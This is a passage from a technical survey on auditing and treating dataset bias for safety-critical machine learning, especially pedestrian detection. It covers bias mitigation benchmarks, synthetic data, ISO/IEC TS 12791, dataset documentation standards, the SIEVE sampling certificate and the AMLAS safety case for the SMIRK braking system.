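| UTKFace, by race | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| FairFace, by sex | 66.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Facet, by sex | 64.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin), by age | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Fitz17k (skin), by skin tone | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
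| Waterbirds, by background | 84.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

Resampling widened the gap between the groups on six of the seven datasets. Group DRO narrowed it on five but improved results for the worse-off group on only two. On CelebA, FairFace and Facet, it narrowed the gap by making results worse for both groups. Random alteration widened the gap on five datasets, but the worse-off group did at least as well as before on all seven. A safety engineer would usually prefer that outcome, but would miss it by looking only at the gap.

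Most of these differences are below one point and each figure averages only five runs, so the exact ranking means little. Overall, balancing often fails to remove a model's bias, and specialised methods seldom beat careful ordinary training. This fits the earlier finding that balancing sex or race hardly helped two large radiology models. Tan and colleagues also warn that results on Waterbirds may overstate how well treatments work. Several methods that improved both accuracy and fairness there failed to do so on datasets of people, perhaps because a misleading background is easier to correct than a difference between social groups.

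Worst-group training protects only the groups the developer has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds groups, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods. Similarly, a detector trained with a "night" group made up of lit shopping streets could be unprepared for a country lane.

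### Synthetic images

A simulator can produce scenes that would be too dangerous to film, such as a child running out in front of a car, and it records the exact position of everyone in them. Developers can vary one condition at a time, for example by rendering the same child at ten light levels. Generative models work from examples instead of explicit three-dimensional scenes. They can turn a daytime photograph into a night one or create a new street from a description, usually with more realistic textures but less certain labels. For example, a model converting a photograph to night may erase a distant pedestrian whose bounding box remains in the labels, or add a pedestrian who has no box.

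Synthetic images differ from real ones in ways that people may overlook but a network can learn, such as sensor noise or the glare around headlights. If the developer in the running example adds 2,000 rendered night pedestrians and no rendered empty streets, signs of rendering become a shortcut for "pedestrian". The developer can reduce this risk by also rendering empty streets and daytime scenes. To check whether such cues remain, the developer can train a separate model to distinguish synthetic from real images, much as a model trained to predict the hospital can reveal hospital-specific cues in X-rays.

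The generator has biases from its own training data. If that data includes few wheelchair users, the generator may depict them rarely, badly or always in the same pose. A generator trained only on the 200 images of pedestrians at night can produce 10,000 pictures, but its information about how people look at night still comes from those 200 images. One trained on a much larger collection can add variety, though the developer then has to audit that collection or at least a sample of the output. Simulators reflect the choices of the artists who built their characters, clothes and streets.

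The deciding test is to train the detector with and without the synthetic images and compare the two versions on real images. A drop in the miss rate from 30% to 3% on rendered images of children shows improvement only on rendered images. The audit should count real and synthetic examples separately, because a condition that appears only in synthetic images still lacks real evidence.

### Treatment over the life cycle

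In October 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, a technical specification that organises bias treatment by the stages of a system's life. It covers models that sort inputs into classes or predict numbers. The table follows the wording of the specification's final draft and adds examples about pedestrians.

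| Stage | Main tasks | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Identify the people affected, the operating conditions, the data sources and the acceptance criteria | Include pedestrians, who never chose to use the car |
| Design and development | Examine features, metadata and labelling, and consider adjusting the data | Mix images with known answers into the labellers' work |
| Verification and validation | Test the data, the model and the whole system for each group at risk | Measure the miss rate for children, including extreme cases |
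| Operation | Monitor, re-evaluate and log | Repeat the tests before launching in a new city |
| Disposal | Keep the documents and data needed to investigate past incidents | Keep the training images after withdrawing a detector |

Developers must set the acceptance criteria before they evaluate the system and justify them in writing. They should also choose treatment techniques at inception, which makes it harder to try many methods and report only the one that scored best by chance.

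The draft specification lists techniques without ranking them and sets no limits for acceptable bias. Some of its advice needs adapting to the application. For example, it states that raising a decision threshold tends to give more people a positive outcome. That is true when a lender rejects applicants above a certain risk, but raising a pedestrian detector's confidence threshold makes it miss more people. The draft also requires test data to be representative, and training data too unless the learning algorithm is specifically designed for unrepresentative data. Yet it suggests a more even distribution of categories as a treatment for bias, so a developer who deliberately adds rare night scenes should explain how the training method allows for them.

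### Checking the treated model

A model trained on a treated dataset is a new model, so the old test results no longer apply. Training a small YOLO detector further on CityPersons, as described earlier, narrowed some gaps between subgroups and widened another. Tan and colleagues propose a rule they call "fairness without harm", which requires the treated model's expected error for every group to be no higher than the ordinary model's. Developers can apply this rule to each subgroup in the hazard analysis, allowing for chance variation, in addition to the absolute limits in the safety requirements.

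The check needs data that wasn't used to choose the treatment. In the same benchmark, Tan and colleagues found that retraining a network's last layer on balanced data improved performance for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation data, but on only two when measured on the test data. Group DRO improved performance for both groups on two datasets in validation and on one in the test, where it made performance worse for both groups on five. A developer who tries many treatments and keeps the one with the best validation score is likely to see part of the gain disappear on new data.

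Changing the proportions in a dataset also distorts the probabilities that the model reports, and developers may have to apply the odds correction described earlier separately to day and night. In the running example, reweighting raised the effective share of night images containing pedestrians from 20% to 40%. A reported 60% chance of a pedestrian at night therefore becomes 36% after correction, while the same 60% by day becomes 62%. *MAVias* (2024) gives a general formula of this kind for models trained on evenly balanced labels, which adds the logarithm of a label's original frequency in each condition to the model's raw score. A developer might still prefer the uncorrected score for braking because it makes the car more cautious at night, but should not use that score as a probability in a risk calculation.

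### What to do with residual bias

If a bias remains after treatment, the developer can restrict where and how the system works, for instance by excluding unlit roads from a car's operational design domain. The car must then recognise the excluded conditions reliably, so a car barred from driving in fog needs a fog detector that also works at night. The developer can't exclude children from city streets, so a high miss rate for children calls for a lower speed or a better system.

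Another sensor may detect people whom the camera misses. If the camera misses 11% of pedestrians at night and a thermal camera misses 10%, both miss the same pedestrian 1.1% of the time when their errors are independent. If they tend to miss the same people, such as those half hidden behind parked cars, they can jointly miss as many as 10%. Testers therefore have to run both sensors on the same scenes and count joint misses. Braking whenever either sensor detects a person will also produce more false alarms.

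Warnings about bias help people who can act on them. ISO/IEC requires organisations to tell relevant stakeholders when a system is correct more often for some groups than others, and to explain why. A radiologist who knows that a model often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain can read those X-rays more carefully. But a driver who has stopped watching the road may react too late, and the pedestrian receives no warning. ISO/IEC also recommends technical alerts when a system operates outside its limits or receives inputs unlike those in its tests, along with a way for users to report problems and obtain redress.

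Monitoring can't rely only on the system's own detections, because a car has no record of a person it never detected. People can label a random sample of frames, including ones that the detector reported as empty. In Scarone's simulations, lenders solved a similar problem by approving a few applicants whom the model would have rejected, and 2% to 5% of the rejected group was enough to diagnose how distorted the data had become. Rare failures need much larger samples. If one frame in 10,000 contains a child whom the detector missed, labelling 10,000 frames will uncover about one such child on average, and often none. Monitoring is suitable only for a bias whose risk is already acceptable, because the cars collect the evidence while driving near people they may fail to detect.

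## Recording an audit so that others can check it

An audit report might state that a street dataset contains enough pedestrians at night. An outside assessor can do little with that sentence, because "enough", "night" and even "the dataset" could each mean several things. To repeat the audit, the assessor needs details like these, invented here for the 10,000-image dataset of the previous section:

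| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | Version 3.2, 10,000 images, with a cryptographic hash |
| Collection history | Two cars with the same camera, four cities, March to August |
| Requirement | At least 1,000 night images with pedestrians, because the car will drive at night |
| Test | A script counts images tagged "night" that have a pedestrian box; two people check 200 of the tags |
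| Result | 200 images; the crew must film 800 more before release |
| Exclusions | 340 night images discarded because of motion blur |
| Accepted gap | No snow, because the car does not drive in snow; approved by a named engineer |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the files. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so the assessor can confirm that these are the files used to train the detector.

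Excluding data can itself create bias. Motion blur is worst in the dark, so a rule that discards blurred images removes mostly night scenes, and the sharp ones that remain make the detector look better than it is. The accepted gap also depends on the car's ability to recognise snow, which is outside the dataset, so the record should identify the test of that ability.

People's judgements of labels vary, unlike a script's counts, so auditors should keep each labeller's answer as well as the final label. Otherwise the assessor cannot calculate how often labellers agreed or find a correct answer that a majority vote discarded.

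The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), which covers all kinds of safety-related data, requires organisations that claim conformance to verify their data requirements, document which ones the data meet, and justify any that the data do not fully meet. They must also record the remaining risks, typically in the safety case, and reassess the evidence whenever the data or their use changes.

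### Datasheets and Croissant

The best-known format for such records is datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021. A datasheet is a questionnaire that the dataset's creators answer in prose. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the creators state why and for whom they made the dataset, what it contains, what errors it has, which uses are unsuitable, and how and when they will distribute it. If the data describe people, the creators also state whether the dataset identifies subgroups, for example by gender or race.

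Software has difficulty using answers written in free prose. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends Croissant, a file format that describes a dataset in named fields. The extension, Croissant-RAI, has fields for how people collected and labelled the data, who the labellers were, and what biases and limitations the creators know of. The collection period has its own field, so a program could search thousands of datasets for those with no winter recordings. Many of the other fields still contain prose, so a program can find the paragraph on known biases but cannot easily judge it.

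In February 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons (2026) released Croissant 1.1, which can link each file or record to its source data, the processing steps, and the person or software responsible. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but this is little evidence of auditing, because hosting platforms can generate the technical fields from the files. Someone who knows the dataset's history has to supply the rest. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring the responsible-AI fields for dataset submissions in 2026. The organisers flag submissions that lack them (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The US standards agency NIST released draft documentation templates in July 2026, which it hopes will become a voluntary standard.

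A completed form can still mislead, because validation software checks only that the fields are filled in correctly. Its answers may also be true of the whole dataset but not of the part that matters. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, a text dataset covering four countries. The dataset's overall documentation is exemplary, but labellers of the Kenyan part agreed barely more than they would by chance (kappa 0.13). For the same reason, a street dataset needs separate label-quality figures for day and night.

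### How completely developers document public datasets

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often papers that introduce datasets contain the information Croissant has fields for. People checked the results for 102 papers, and the results for another 500 came from a language model alone.

| Information | Checked by people | Read by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
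| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Analysis of label quality | 67% | 43% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Who the labellers were | 43% | 30% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |
| Missing data | 13% | 5% |

Almost every paper mentions some limitation, but most omit facts that an assessor would need to investigate it, such as the collection period. The model may have overlooked some information, and the researchers chose the two groups of papers differently, so the gap between the columns has no single explanation. The survey counts any relevant statement, however thin, but excludes information that appears only on a dataset's web page.

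The pages meant to describe shared datasets are often empty. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing datasets, in which only 30.9% of dataset repositories had a non-empty description. Those repositories accounted for 95% of downloads, so popular datasets were much better documented than the rest. Even in the descriptions of the most popular datasets, the section on biases and other considerations for use made up only about 2% of the text.

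Medical datasets have a similar weakness. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) scored four widely used imaging collections on 22 points, and their totals ranged from 20% to 39%. They averaged only 8% on the five points about the history of the labels: who made them, with what qualifications and software, when, and who reviewed them. Muthu and Shalen designed the scoring around their own proposed standard. They gave half marks for information that exists but is not machine-readable, so a low score doesn't always mean that the information is missing.

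### The rating of public driving datasets

The most relevant survey for driving data is by Abbaspour and colleagues, who compared published documentation with the nine dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800. They counted evidence as explicit if a publication documented something that matched the standard's definition of the property, such as a stated procedure or a versioned file, and as partial if there was some support but the property was "not fully specified, quantified, or auditable". The table adds a fourth real-world dataset, DAIR-V2X, to the three mentioned earlier, and includes the ageing of data.

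| Property | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo | DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, integrity, traceability, verifiability | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Accuracy, completeness, representativeness | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Independence | Partial | None | None | None |
| Temporality (ageing and updating) | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Independence of training and test data is the property most often undocumented. None of the four datasets has explicit evidence of accuracy, completeness or representativeness either, the properties most directly related to missing conditions and wrong labels. The explicit ratings are mostly for things researchers need in order to compare models, such as sensor calibration and shared evaluation software.

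The ratings involve judgement. Under the stated definition, documented labelling rules or a quality process count as explicit evidence of accuracy, but Abbaspour and colleagues marked datasets down for not publishing measured error rates. That stricter reading is more useful for safety, though another assessor might apply it differently. The ratings also describe a dataset's documentation, not the data itself. KITTI's "partial" for accuracy does not show that the dataset has missing labels, yet Penquitt and colleagues found 228 unmarked pedestrians in 1,497 images.

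### Certificates based on sampling

Checking all of a large dataset is often too expensive, so an auditor draws a sample and has to decide when to stop. Suppose a requirement allows at most 1% of bounding boxes to be wrong. By the arithmetic used earlier for children, 299 random boxes with no errors support the claim with 95% confidence, and so do 473 with at most one error. An auditor who plans to check 299 but extends the sample to 473 after finding one error gives the dataset two chances to pass. A dataset with exactly 1% wrong boxes then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension raises that figure.

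Mbodji and colleagues propose a certificate, SIEVE, that lets auditors keep sampling without this problem. It uses a confidence sequence, which is an interval for the true error rate *p* that the auditor recalculates after every item. If *Lₜ* and *Uₜ* are its limits after *t* items, the aim is

P(*Lₜ* ≤ *p* ≤ *Uₜ* for every *t* ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. The auditor can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

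A simple way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted error probability, δ, among all possible sample sizes. The auditor allows δ/2 after one item, δ/6 after two, δ/12 after three, and in general δ/(*t*(*t* + 1)) after *t* items. These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the audit lasts. Each interval must be wider than an ordinary one because its share is smaller than δ.

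SIEVE uses a formula that gives narrower intervals. If the observed error rate is *p̂*, the interval contains every rate *p* for which

*t* × *d*(*p̂*, *p*) < ln(2 log₂(2*t*)/δ)

where *d*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a yes-or-no result, and it grows as *p* becomes a worse explanation of the sample. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side rises only from 5.7 at 100 items to 6.7 at a million. Strictly, that is slightly too slow to cover an audit of unlimited length, so a working version would need a somewhat larger term and more samples.

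The auditor compares the interval with the tolerance. If the upper limit is at or below the tolerance, the dataset is "clean" for that property. If the lower limit is at or above it, the dataset is "dirty". Otherwise the result is "pending" and sampling continues. For a tolerance of 1%, a dataset is marked "clean" after about 600 sampled items if none has an error, roughly twice the 299 items in the fixed plan.

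In the SIEVE paper's worked example, the tolerance is 0.5% and an auditor finds 7 errors in 2,500 items. The paper gives an interval of 0.13% to 0.48% and the result "clean", but its formula gives about 0.05% to 0.83%, which means "pending". At the same observed error rate, the auditor would need to check about 11,000 items to reach "clean".

SIEVE also divides the work among several parties. A sponsor submits the hash of the dataset, the tolerances and the checking programs. A public random seed determines which items to check, so the sponsor cannot pick favourable ones. Volunteers run the checks, arbiters repeat them, and a blockchain keeps a record that nobody can alter without being noticed.

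All of this is still a proposal, and Mbodji and colleagues leave trials of the certificate to future work. They interviewed 18 people, 15 of them software engineering researchers, and checked the documentation of five datasets of computer code against five properties that users need. Only two of the 25 checks gave a clear "yes".

SIEVE also suits code better than street images because it assumes a check that always gives the same answer, such as a program testing whether software builds. Deciding whether a box contains a pedestrian takes people, who disagree and can make the same mistakes. A single certificate can also hide a concentrated bias. If 1% of 4,000 pedestrian labels are wrong and all 40 errors are among the 200 labels for pedestrians at night, the error rate at night is 20%. Auditors would need a separate certificate for each condition that matters to safety.

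### Who does the audit

Developers, separate teams in the same company and outside bodies bring different strengths to an audit:

| Auditor | Access | Knowledge | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All files, including discarded images | Knows how and why the team made each choice | Wants to release the product |
| Separate team in the company | Usually the same files | Knows the product but did not build the dataset | Does not have to defend the dataset, but has the same employer |
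| Outside body | Whatever the developer or the law provides | Can compare companies, but has to learn the system | Depends on who pays and who chooses the auditor |

A developer is best placed to record how the data was collected, but may not see which details matter to others. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from a datasheet. They often struggled to prioritise the needs of the dataset's users, and did not connect the questions with the harms that the datasheet was meant to prevent. An assessor can quickly find what the written record is missing by trying to rerun the audit from it.

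Outsiders have found some of the most serious faults in public datasets. Lilja and colleagues, who did not create nuScenes or Argoverse 2, showed that the training and test streets in these datasets overlapped. Abbaspour and colleagues credit this study with the clearest evidence on the independence of training and test data. The study was possible because anyone can download the datasets. Outsiders can check a carmaker's private dataset only if the company allows it.

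Outside auditors have interests too. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient, and one who sells a competing product or standard may be too harsh. A sensible arrangement for a serious hazard is that the developer supplies the record and the files, and someone who does not answer to the development team chooses the sample and repeats the critical tests.

Privacy limits what even a willing developer can show. LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, each marked by four radiologists whose identities were removed. When Muthu and Shalen converted 100 of the scans to their format, they could name the annotator only as a "Radiologist Panel". An assessor can still measure how much the four readings of a scan differ, but cannot find out whether one radiologist overlooked small nodules throughout the collection. Giving each radiologist a consistent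 code number would have allowed that check without revealing names, although colleagues in a small team might guess who was who. Blurring faces in street images protects the people in them but makes it harder to check their age or skin tone, and the law restricts the use of some of this information.

Trade secrecy causes similar problems, because a company may refuse to hand over images or the rules it uses to select them. The assessor can instead work on the company's premises, or send a script and receive only the counts. The company should commit to a hash of the complete dataset before the assessor chooses the random sample, so that nobody can replace awkward images. The hash doesn't reveal what the company left out before calculating it, so the assessor also needs the driving logs to look for omissions. If the cars recorded 50 hours at night and the dataset contains images from only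 12 of them, the company has to explain why the other 38 are missing.

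## Using audit results in a safety case

The audit record in the previous section showed that a street dataset contained 200 images of pedestrians at night, when 1,000 were required. To use this result in a safety case, developers must connect it to a claim about the car. They must explain why 1,000 images would be enough and what else has to be true before the car may drive at night. AMLAS, the machine learning guidance introduced earlier, includes a template for this part of the argument.

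### The AMLAS data argument

The template is a tree of claims, each labelled with a G for "goal" and a number. Developers fill in the details of their own system and attach supporting documents.

| Claim | Content | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1 | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | All the documents below |
| G3.2 | The data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible | Data requirements justification report |
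| G3.3 | The data meet those requirements | Data generation log, with the validation results below |
| G3.4 | The data are relevant | Validation results for relevance |
| G3.5 | The data are complete | Validation results for completeness |
| G3.6 | The data are accurate | Validation results for accuracy |
| G3.7 | The data are balanced | Validation results for balance |

Developers argue G3.2 and G3.3 separately because either can fail on its own. A dataset can meet every requirement and still be useless for night driving if no requirement covers it. The justification report therefore has to link each requirement to the model's safety requirements, usually through expert review and statistical analysis. For the stop-sign detector described earlier, the report would have to explain why the developers need equal numbers of stop signs and wildlife warnings.

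The data generation log records how the developers collected, processed and added to the data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a heart disease model whose developers estimate missing blood pressure readings from patients' ages. An assessor who saw only the finished dataset would treat those estimates as measurements.

The validation results then show how the data compare with the requirements. If an American hospital supplied the data for a British system, the validators must explain how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries. Developers must also justify any failure of the data to meet a requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which would be impractical to film. That explains why the images are missing, but the developers still need other evidence that the car will stop for the child, such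 as a test with a dummy.

### SMIRK, an open example

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases. The most complete public example for a pedestrian detector is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built for a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole AMLAS argument for SMIRK's machine learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and 185 GB of data. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

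SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit in less than four seconds. When it finds one, a small YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, then compares the detected object with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much from it. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes both checks. The filter is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian.

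The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between open fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements, grouped under the four AMLAS properties and largely adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues' earlier study of pedestrian crossings. For example, the data must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Two of the balance requirements call for fairness with respect to gender and age.

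A script generated the data by moving simulated people past a stationary car:

| Movement | Variations | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the left | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances | 280 |
| Crossing from the right | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances | 280 |
| Walking or running towards the car | 4 speeds × 7 positions across the road | 28 |
| Walking or running away from it | 4 speeds × 7 positions across the road | 28 |

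Each of the simulator's eight human figures went through all 616 scenarios, which makes 4,928. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes, for which the car should not brake. The developers then divided the figures and shapes between three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
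| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No human figure appears in more than one dataset, so the detector cannot score well by memorising a particular person. The scenery, however, is almost the same in all three datasets. As Borg and colleagues acknowledge, nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so the detector has seen hardly any of the objects it might mistake for people on a real road. Its low false-alarm rate in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on real roads.

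### Results for each subgroup

The published counts for the verification data give these miss rates, first for the detector alone and then for the detector with the anomaly filter:

| Subgroup | Images with a pedestrian | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Man (the construction worker) | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
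| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 16% | 22% |
| Closer than 50 metres | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 metres | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The child has the highest miss rate of the three figures, almost entirely because of images where it is more than 80 metres away. With the filter, SMIRK missed the child in 0.6% of images within 80 metres and in 24% of those further away. Beyond 80 metres, it missed the two adults only 10 times in about 33,700 images. The child's size is the likely reason. If the child is two-thirds as tall as an adult, it looks as small at 80 metres as an adult would at 120, and the development data stop at 100 metres.

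These distant misses matter little for SMIRK. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so the radar does not normally pass an object to the detector until it is within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues therefore treat anything beyond 80 metres as outside the ODD. A child running towards the car could trigger the check at about 94 metres, but the detector would have more chances to detect the child as the distance shrank.

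The construction worker is a more serious problem, which is not visible in the overall results. The filter added 2,762 misses within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the worker. Since each pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, the worker should appear in about a third of the 86,856 images in that range. The filter alone therefore made SMIRK miss the worker in roughly 9% of the worker's images within 50 metres. The safety requirement allows a miss rate of 7% for pedestrians overall. SMIRK meets it with 3.4%, but would fail if the same limit applied to each pedestrian figure.

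Borg and colleagues call children "the most troublesome slice of data" and show that SMIRK meets its requirements for them. Within braking range, SMIRK performs much worse on the worker. The developers had trained its filter, a safeguard against unfamiliar objects, on only three adults in casual and business clothes, so it probably treated work clothes as an anomaly. When the filter rejects someone, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver, so the gap in the training data led to missed pedestrians. SMIRK still braked in all four of the full driving tests that featured the worker.

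### What SMIRK's developers can claim about children

To check for balance, Borg and colleagues pooled the three datasets and compared them with Swedish statistics:

| | Population | Pedestrian accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0 to 19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

Children's share of the data is less than half their share of all accidents, although they look well represented when compared with fatal accidents alone. Pooling the datasets also hides the absence of children from the development data. Under the 2021 AMLAS guidance, the validation results must show that *each* dataset meets the requirements. Paterson and colleagues later relaxed this for verification data, which need not be balanced, but that makes the absence of children from the development data more important. The published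 evidence does not support SMIRK's claim of age balance (part of G3.7).

Every child in the simulator is also the same boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. The 67,534 images show him at many distances and angles, but they are a sample of one for studying how children differ from one another. The comparison between men and women is just as limited because it uses one businesswoman and one construction worker, so any effect of sex is mixed up with the effect of clothes.

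The developers can still make the narrower claim that a detector trained only on adults found one unfamiliar boy in more than 99% of images within 80 metres, in simulated daylight on an open road. This is useful evidence that the detector can generalise beyond the figures it was trained on, and keeping the boy out of the development data made the test harder. However, the result does not support a claim about girls, toddlers or children in winter coats.

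Borg and colleagues answer part of this objection by defining the ODD's pedestrians as the figures in the simulator's catalogue. The catalogue contains no girls, so leaving them out of the dataset doesn't make it incomplete. The reasoning is circular but sound as long as SMIRK stays in the simulator. If the system moved to a real road, the population would change and the developers would have to argue relevance, completeness and balance again from the start.

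The restricted ODD does not justify missing data for cases inside it. The boy is within the ODD, so the developers need to either justify his absence from the development data or reword the requirement. The same applies to people standing still. The requirements include them, but every figure in the 4,928 scenarios moves at one to four metres per second. Standing people often have their legs together, a posture in which the detectors tested earlier missed more pedestrians. SMIRK did brake for stationary people in its driving tests, but only a few of the 25 tests included one.

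### Why good data cannot prove that a model is safe

Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model. G3.2 claims only that good data make such a model possible. Developers can still choose an unsuitable network, stop training too early or set the wrong confidence threshold. SMIRK's detector reported false objects within 80 metres at about twice the permitted rate. Adding the filter fixed this but caused the problem with the worker, though the data had not changed. Passing an audit also does not rule out harmful effects that the audit was not looking for.

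AMLAS therefore combines the data argument with separate arguments about training, verification and deployment. Model tests show whether the detector learned what it could from the data. Tests of the whole system show whether its remaining errors lead to collisions. SMIRK's developers selected 25 driving tests with pedestrians out of 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the two failures, better training data would not have helped, because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop.

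Installing a model can also change it. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector developed with one software library but run in the car with a lighter one that stores the parameters less precisely. The developers therefore have to repeat the verification tests on the car's computer.

While the car is driving, runtime monitors check whether the data argument's assumptions, such as daylight, still hold. SMIRK's developers first gave the anomaly filter the entire camera image, and it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it could not distinguish people from simple shapes, because the background made up most of the image. They switched to the area around the detected object, which made the filter better at its main job. A real car would probably need a second monitor to detect when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

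Field data can reveal hazards that nobody had considered. Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer exposed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Someone auditing the dataset against the original hazards would have had no reason to check the size of the marked areas. After such a discovery, developers have to revise the hazard analysis, and then possibly the data requirements and the dataset.

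### How much confidence the data evidence deserves

A safety case diagram doesn't show whether the document supporting a claim is thorough or careless. Safety engineers therefore mark certain places on the diagram as assurance claim points, where developers must supply a second argument for trusting the item at that point. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues put one such point on the development data and another on the test data.

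One safety case template lists the properties the data should have, what the developers did to achieve each one, and the resulting evidence. In one example, a model has to interpret scans from British hospitals, which use four types of MRI machine. The evidence for completeness is that the training set contains scans from all four. This would be true even if one type had supplied only a single scan, so a critic could fairly ask how many came from each.

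Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish three things that may need such support: the context, the evidence and the inference from one to the other claims. Applied to SMIRK's claim about age, they lead to different questions:

| Needs support | Question | Answer for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Do the eight figures represent everyone in the ODD? | Yes in the simulator, no on a real road |
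| Evidence | Do the validation results show age balance in each dataset? | No, only in the pooled data |
| Inference | Does age balance ensure that the detector finds children? | No, so the developers also need subgroup tests |

A confidence argument should give grounds for believing the item, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why they are too small to matter. For SMIRK, the absence of a child from the development data is an obvious source of doubt. The low miss rate for the boy within 80 metres is reasonable, though limited, evidence against this doubt.

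Burton and Herd also separate kinds of doubt that a single percentage tends to blur. They use a scale with four levels:

| Level | Source of doubt | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation | The detector finds the boy in one frame and misses him in the next |
| 2 | Limited measurement | SMIRK missed him in 294 of 50,696 images within 80 metres |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | All the images show the same simulated boy |
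| 4 | Poor understanding of the problem | Nobody knows which features of a child the detector relies on |

If the images were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in the second row would be 0.51% to 0.65%. Ten times as many images of the boy would narrow that range but would not reduce the doubt at levels 3 and 4, so a large sample can give a misleading sense of certainty. To reduce the doubt at level 3, the developers would need images of more children, preferably real children.

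Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the difference between the failure rate that developers estimate and the rate that occurs in use. Burton had earlier noted that this gap matters more as the permitted failure rate falls, because a lower limit demands a more exact estimate. Developers can rarely run enough tests to get one, so they also need evidence about what causes the errors and how well the rest of the system catches them. A dataset audit can help provide this evidence. For example, if an audit finds no children in the development data, developers know to test most heavily on children, although the audit cannot measure how often the system misses them.

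### Objections to audits as safety evidence

Burton and Herd accept that an audit checks only what someone thought to require. They regard this as a severe uncertainty for pedestrian detection because no one can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. One of their remedies is to change the task so that the car has to brake for any obstacle, human or not, which makes the definition matter much less. SMIRK's developers could not easily do this because they wanted the system to ignore everything except people.

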